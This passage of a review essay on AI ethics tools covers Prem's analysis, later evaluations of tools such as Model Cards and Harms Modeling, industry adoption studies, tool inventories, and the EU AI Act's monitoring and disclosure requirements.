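In this paper Prem argues that studying AI ethics or privacy in isolation is not enough. He describes a causal chain: cheaper hardware made online platforms possible, the platforms collected personal data on a vast scale, and companies used the data to predict and influence people, which made the largest companies very powerful. A privacy algorithm may be valuable, but it acts on only one part of this chain. Prem warns against "technological solutionism", the belief that a technical fix can solve a social problem, which Wong and colleagues also criticise. He is closer to Wong and colleagues here than in the review because he considers the power of large companies, although he is mainly concerned with power over society,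 and they with power inside the workplace.

Prem acknowledges that, because it takes a wider view, digital humanism can't yet serve as a guideline for building IT systems and has few technological alternatives to offer. He had made much the same complaint about ethical frameworks a year earlier. He also observes that companies have begun to reinterpret the movement, focusing on things like user-friendly interfaces and inclusivity, and that they find it harder to accept limits on their own power.

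By 2026, in the lecture *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, Prem was presenting principlism as one of several ethical theories, alongside those based on consequences, duty, virtue and care. He writes in his slides that ethics gives guidance but is "not a path to one correct design". He describes design as a continuous democratic process in which people debate norms, build systems, analyse the results and debate again. He still lists how to design ethically aligned systems as an open question, and his slides contain only brief directions for doing so: attention to context, accepted standards and "prototype solutions".

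The last of these resembles the standard situations he proposed in the review. The lecture also presents the European Digital Humanism Initiative, whose partners include his consultancy and TU Wien. One of the initiative's aims is to support change with "commendable industry practices", and its planned outputs include a collection of success stories.

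## How later research has used the review and tested the tools

Some researchers cite Prem's review only to show that the subject has been studied before. Others have taken tools from it or objected to its method.

Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, cite Prem's review once, as one of 13 references for the statement that the field had turned to putting principles into practice. They then built an online guide for developers from Morley and colleagues' grid, not from Prem's groups. In January 2024 they sent a survey about the guide to 40 companies working on self-driving vehicles and received nine responses. All nine respondents found the guide relatable, but when asked about adoption, only three answered yes and three answered no. Respondents still found the language too general and wanted examples, much the same complaint that had led researchers to look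 for tools.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) also cites the review once, as a study of how far the tools cover existing lists of principles. That description fits Morley and colleagues' grid better than Prem's classification, which starts from the issue each approach is said to address.

Silva, Moreira and colleagues (2025) discuss Prem's review in more detail in *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*. They summarise his categories and repeat his point that nobody has settled what "interpretability" means or how to implement it. They also object that Prem, Morley and colleagues, Wong and colleagues, and a fourth team analysed the tools "only theoretically". The objection is fair, but Prem's counts do not depend on whether the tools work.

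Silva and colleagues also collected more than 130 tools from five articles, including Prem's review. For *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) assembled their own list by going through every tool in five earlier reviews, including Prem's. When such teams find the same gaps as Prem, they are partly looking at the same material.

### Usable tools and effective tools

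In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. They distinguished usability from effectiveness. A tool is usable if its intended users can apply it easily, and effective if using it causes the change its makers wanted. For example, a datasheet is usable if the makers of a data set can fill it in easily, and effective if fewer people then misuse the data.

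Most of the evaluations examined usability, usually in small qualitative lab studies. Few tested whether the tool changed how people develop AI. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that effectiveness is harder to test, partly because researchers have no agreed measure for many of the tools' goals. They suggest learning from education, where the US government runs a clearinghouse that checks the evidence for teaching methods. All three researchers have developed AI ethics tools themselves, and two worked at Google.

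Kuehnert and colleagues found a similar shortage of evaluation in a larger collection. Only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) came with any sign that their makers had checked usability or effectiveness. Even a hypothetical case study counted as a check, so the share with good evidence of effectiveness is probably much smaller.

### A trial with developers of language models

Silva and colleagues wanted to know whether the tools help people who build language models. They started with 213 tools and kept those that a developer could use on a finished model, that prompted ethical reflection and that covered at least three principles. Eight remained, and the team chose four:

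- **Model Cards**, a form describing a model's intended uses, performance and limits.
- **FactSheets**, a questionnaire that produces a supplier's declaration about an AI service.
- **ALTAI**, the assessment list from the European Commission's expert group.
- **Harms Modeling**, a Microsoft method in which developers rate possible harms by severity, scale, probability and frequency.

The researchers read the questions aloud in interviews and wrote up the answers as finished documents. They then asked the developers to rate each tool from 1 to 5. A pilot with three developers of CAPIVARA, a model for Portuguese, covered all four tools, and the main study covered the two that did best. Eleven developers of four other Portuguese models took part in the main study, and ten returned the final questionnaire. The interviews lasted about 35 hours in total.

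| Tool | Questions or fields | Interview time in pilot | Pilot score (3 people) | Main score (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms Modeling | 94 | 4 hours | 4.67 | 3.6 |
| Model Cards | 25 | 2 hours | 4.33 | 4.1 |
| FactSheets | 119 | 2 hours | 3.67 | Not tested |
| ALTAI | 142 | 3 hours | 2 | Not tested |

ALTAI did worst because the developers could not understand some of its questions, even with the glossary. Its yes-or-no answers also made for poor documentation. But this is the opinion of three people from the same research group as the team that ran the study. Harms Modeling may have benefited from coming last in the pilot, after the developers had practiced with the other tools. In the main study, where the team alternated the order, it fell behind Model Cards.

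None of the ten developers in the main study had assessed the ethics of their model before. Everyone who expressed a view agreed that both tools helped to identify risks. But seven of the eight who gave an opinion on Model Cards, and nine of ten on Harms Modeling, said that finding the ethical considerations with the tool was complicated. When asked whether they would use their preferred tool again, three said yes, five said maybe and two said no.

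The team also gave the developers a list of 24 risks and asked which tool had dealt best with each. In the pilot, two of the three developers said that no tool had covered scams, disinformation campaigns or code for cyberattacks. Two of the three said the same about poor representation of Brazilian and other Portuguese-speaking cultures.

Silva and colleagues conclude that the tools failed to identify potential harms specific to Portuguese. Their pilot supports this better than their main study, in which seven of the ten developers said that one of the two tools had covered the cultural risks. The evidence is stronger for the narrower criticism that neither tool includes questions about slang, accents or regional expressions, so developers have to think of these themselves.

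In Berman and colleagues' terms, this was mostly a test of usability. The scores record what developers thought, and the team did not check whether anyone changed a model afterwards. The pilot developers said that a team is unlikely to alter a finished model for ethical reasons, and they wanted tools for earlier stages as well. Silva and colleagues also excluded algorithms and software libraries from the trial, although these make up the largest part of Prem's count.

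### What happens when companies use the tools

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them. Since 2023, many have reported using AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn or Google's What-If Tool at work, and some teams adapt LIME and SHAP explanations for their own customers.

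As more practitioners have used the tools, some have misused them. Several of the studies found that practitioners did not understand the difference between measures such as disparate impact, which compares approval rates across groups, and equal opportunity. In the earlier lending example, a developer who confused the two could declare the same model fair or unfair. In one study, practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit and then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In another, they tried to remove bias by deleting the applicants' sex from the data, although many fairness methods need that information.

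More than 100 of the 161 studies also report that tools or guidelines are too general for the application, the industry or the stage of development. Teams that build chatbots want to evaluate whole conversations for false statements, emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone, but the standard fairness libraries are made for classifiers. Lenders have to follow the legal definitions of discrimination that apply to lending, and they face limits on collecting demographic data. Only 19 of the studies propose a tool for a particular application, industry or stage.

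These findings, which come from interviews and surveys rather than Prem's corpus, support his view that context matters and Wong and colleagues' emphasis on the workplace. More than 120 studies mention that companies give ethics work less priority than other AI development. Practitioners say they have time only for a superficial check, and a better library would not give them more.

Deng and colleagues' evidence has limits. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Their review therefore shows that many practitioners say they use the tools, but not what share of companies do or whether the resulting systems are fairer. Most participants were in the United States or Europe. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes one of the toolkits whose adoption they describe.

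### Later inventories and Prem's gaps

Newer collections of tools are much larger than Prem's corpus. The OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI listed 703 in March 2024, according to *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 938 tools the catalogue listed by 17 July 2025. Twenty-four of them were trust marks, which certify that a system or organisation meets certain criteria.

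| Inventory | Material | Relation to Prem | Better covered | Thinly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* | 17 reviews, eight of them on health | Includes his review | Design and development | Monitoring, audit and compliance |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | 226 tools | Drew on the tools he reviewed | Data, modelling and testing | Early planning and deployment |
| Papademas and colleagues | 938 catalogue entries | Does not cite him | Transparency, fairness and robustness | Explainability, security and sustainability |

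Kuehnert and colleagues agree with Prem that deployment is neglected, but disagree that data creation is. They found that most tools help designers and developers to collect and process data and to build and test models, which is further evidence against Prem's claim that pre-processing lacked approaches. They found few tools for company leaders, users or the communities that a system affects.

Part of the disagreement may come from Kuehnert and colleagues' method. They recorded the stage a tool deals with, not the stage at which someone uses it, so they placed model cards under statistical modelling even though people read them after release. Two of the researchers independently labelled a small subset of the tools and agreed closely on both stages and roles.

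Papademas and colleagues give the most independent comparison with Prem's review. They confirm the shortage of tools for environmental sustainability. Educational tools were the least common type they found, just as training was among the smaller groups in Prem's count. But the catalogue has relatively few tools for explainability, one of his three leading issues, and many for transparency and robustness, which were rare in his corpus.

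Differences in labelling could account for some of this. Papademas and colleagues kept the OECD's categories without checking them, and the catalogue may list a tool under transparency that Prem would have filed under explainability. The result for robustness is harder to explain this way. Prem's explanation is that engineers favour properties of the system itself, and the robustness result fits it better than his own corpus did.

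### Monitoring after release

*The rise of checkbox AI ethics* reports that few tools exist for monitoring, citing Prem's review and three others. After Hladikova and colleagues removed dead links for their guide, the original grid's monitoring stage contained only a toolkit for defending models against malicious inputs and a law article on the right to reasonable inferences. Neither tracks what a running system does, and the survey respondents asked for more on monitoring.

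The trust marks in the OECD catalogue seem to show the opposite, because they most often cover validation and monitoring. Papademas and colleagues say the same of "most tools and certifications" in their abstract, but their figures on stages cover only the 24 marks. Also, a certificate that requires a company to monitor its system doesn't give it the means to do so.

Companies have meanwhile developed their own practices. Recent studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe teams that record failures and user complaints in internal databases, and some employers now count documentation for continuous evaluation towards staff performance targets. Access to data is increasingly the difficulty. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model may hold user data that would reveal a problem, but the firm that could correct the model never sees that data.

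The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 72, the provider of such a system, such as a software company that sells a lending model, must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system, such as a bank that bought the model, must monitor how it operates and inform the provider of risks.

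The original timetable started on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as lending, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The bank's start date depends on what lawmakers decided about that proposal.

Such duties can affect what companies do even before they apply. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners cite coming regulation, including the AI Act, to persuade managers to pay for ethics work. This supports the suggestion that engineers need more than a technically tractable problem before they work on an issue. But Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and fills in documents without changing its decisions.

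### Information for users

Prem found few tools for deciding what to tell people about a system's weaknesses. Silva and colleagues' trial suggests that developers do not want to publish the fullest account. Eight of the ten developers said the Harms Modeling document revealed more ethical considerations, but nine thought the Model Cards document would inform outsiders better, and it was the only one they wanted to share. They may be right that outsiders would find a shorter document clearer, but Silva and colleagues did not show either document to outsiders.

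Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for the organisation using them, which must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. In Prem's example of a medical system trained on data from too few female patients, the hospital should therefore learn that the system may work less well for women.

That information goes to the hospital, not the patient. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or support decisions about them. This covers a loan applicant, but not a patient whose hospital uses AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. Even then, the bank only has to tell the applicant that it uses such a system and, under Article 86, explain the system's role in some decisions with serious effects. The Act does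 not require the bank to get the applicant's consent to use the system, so it leaves open Prem's question of how people can effectively consent.
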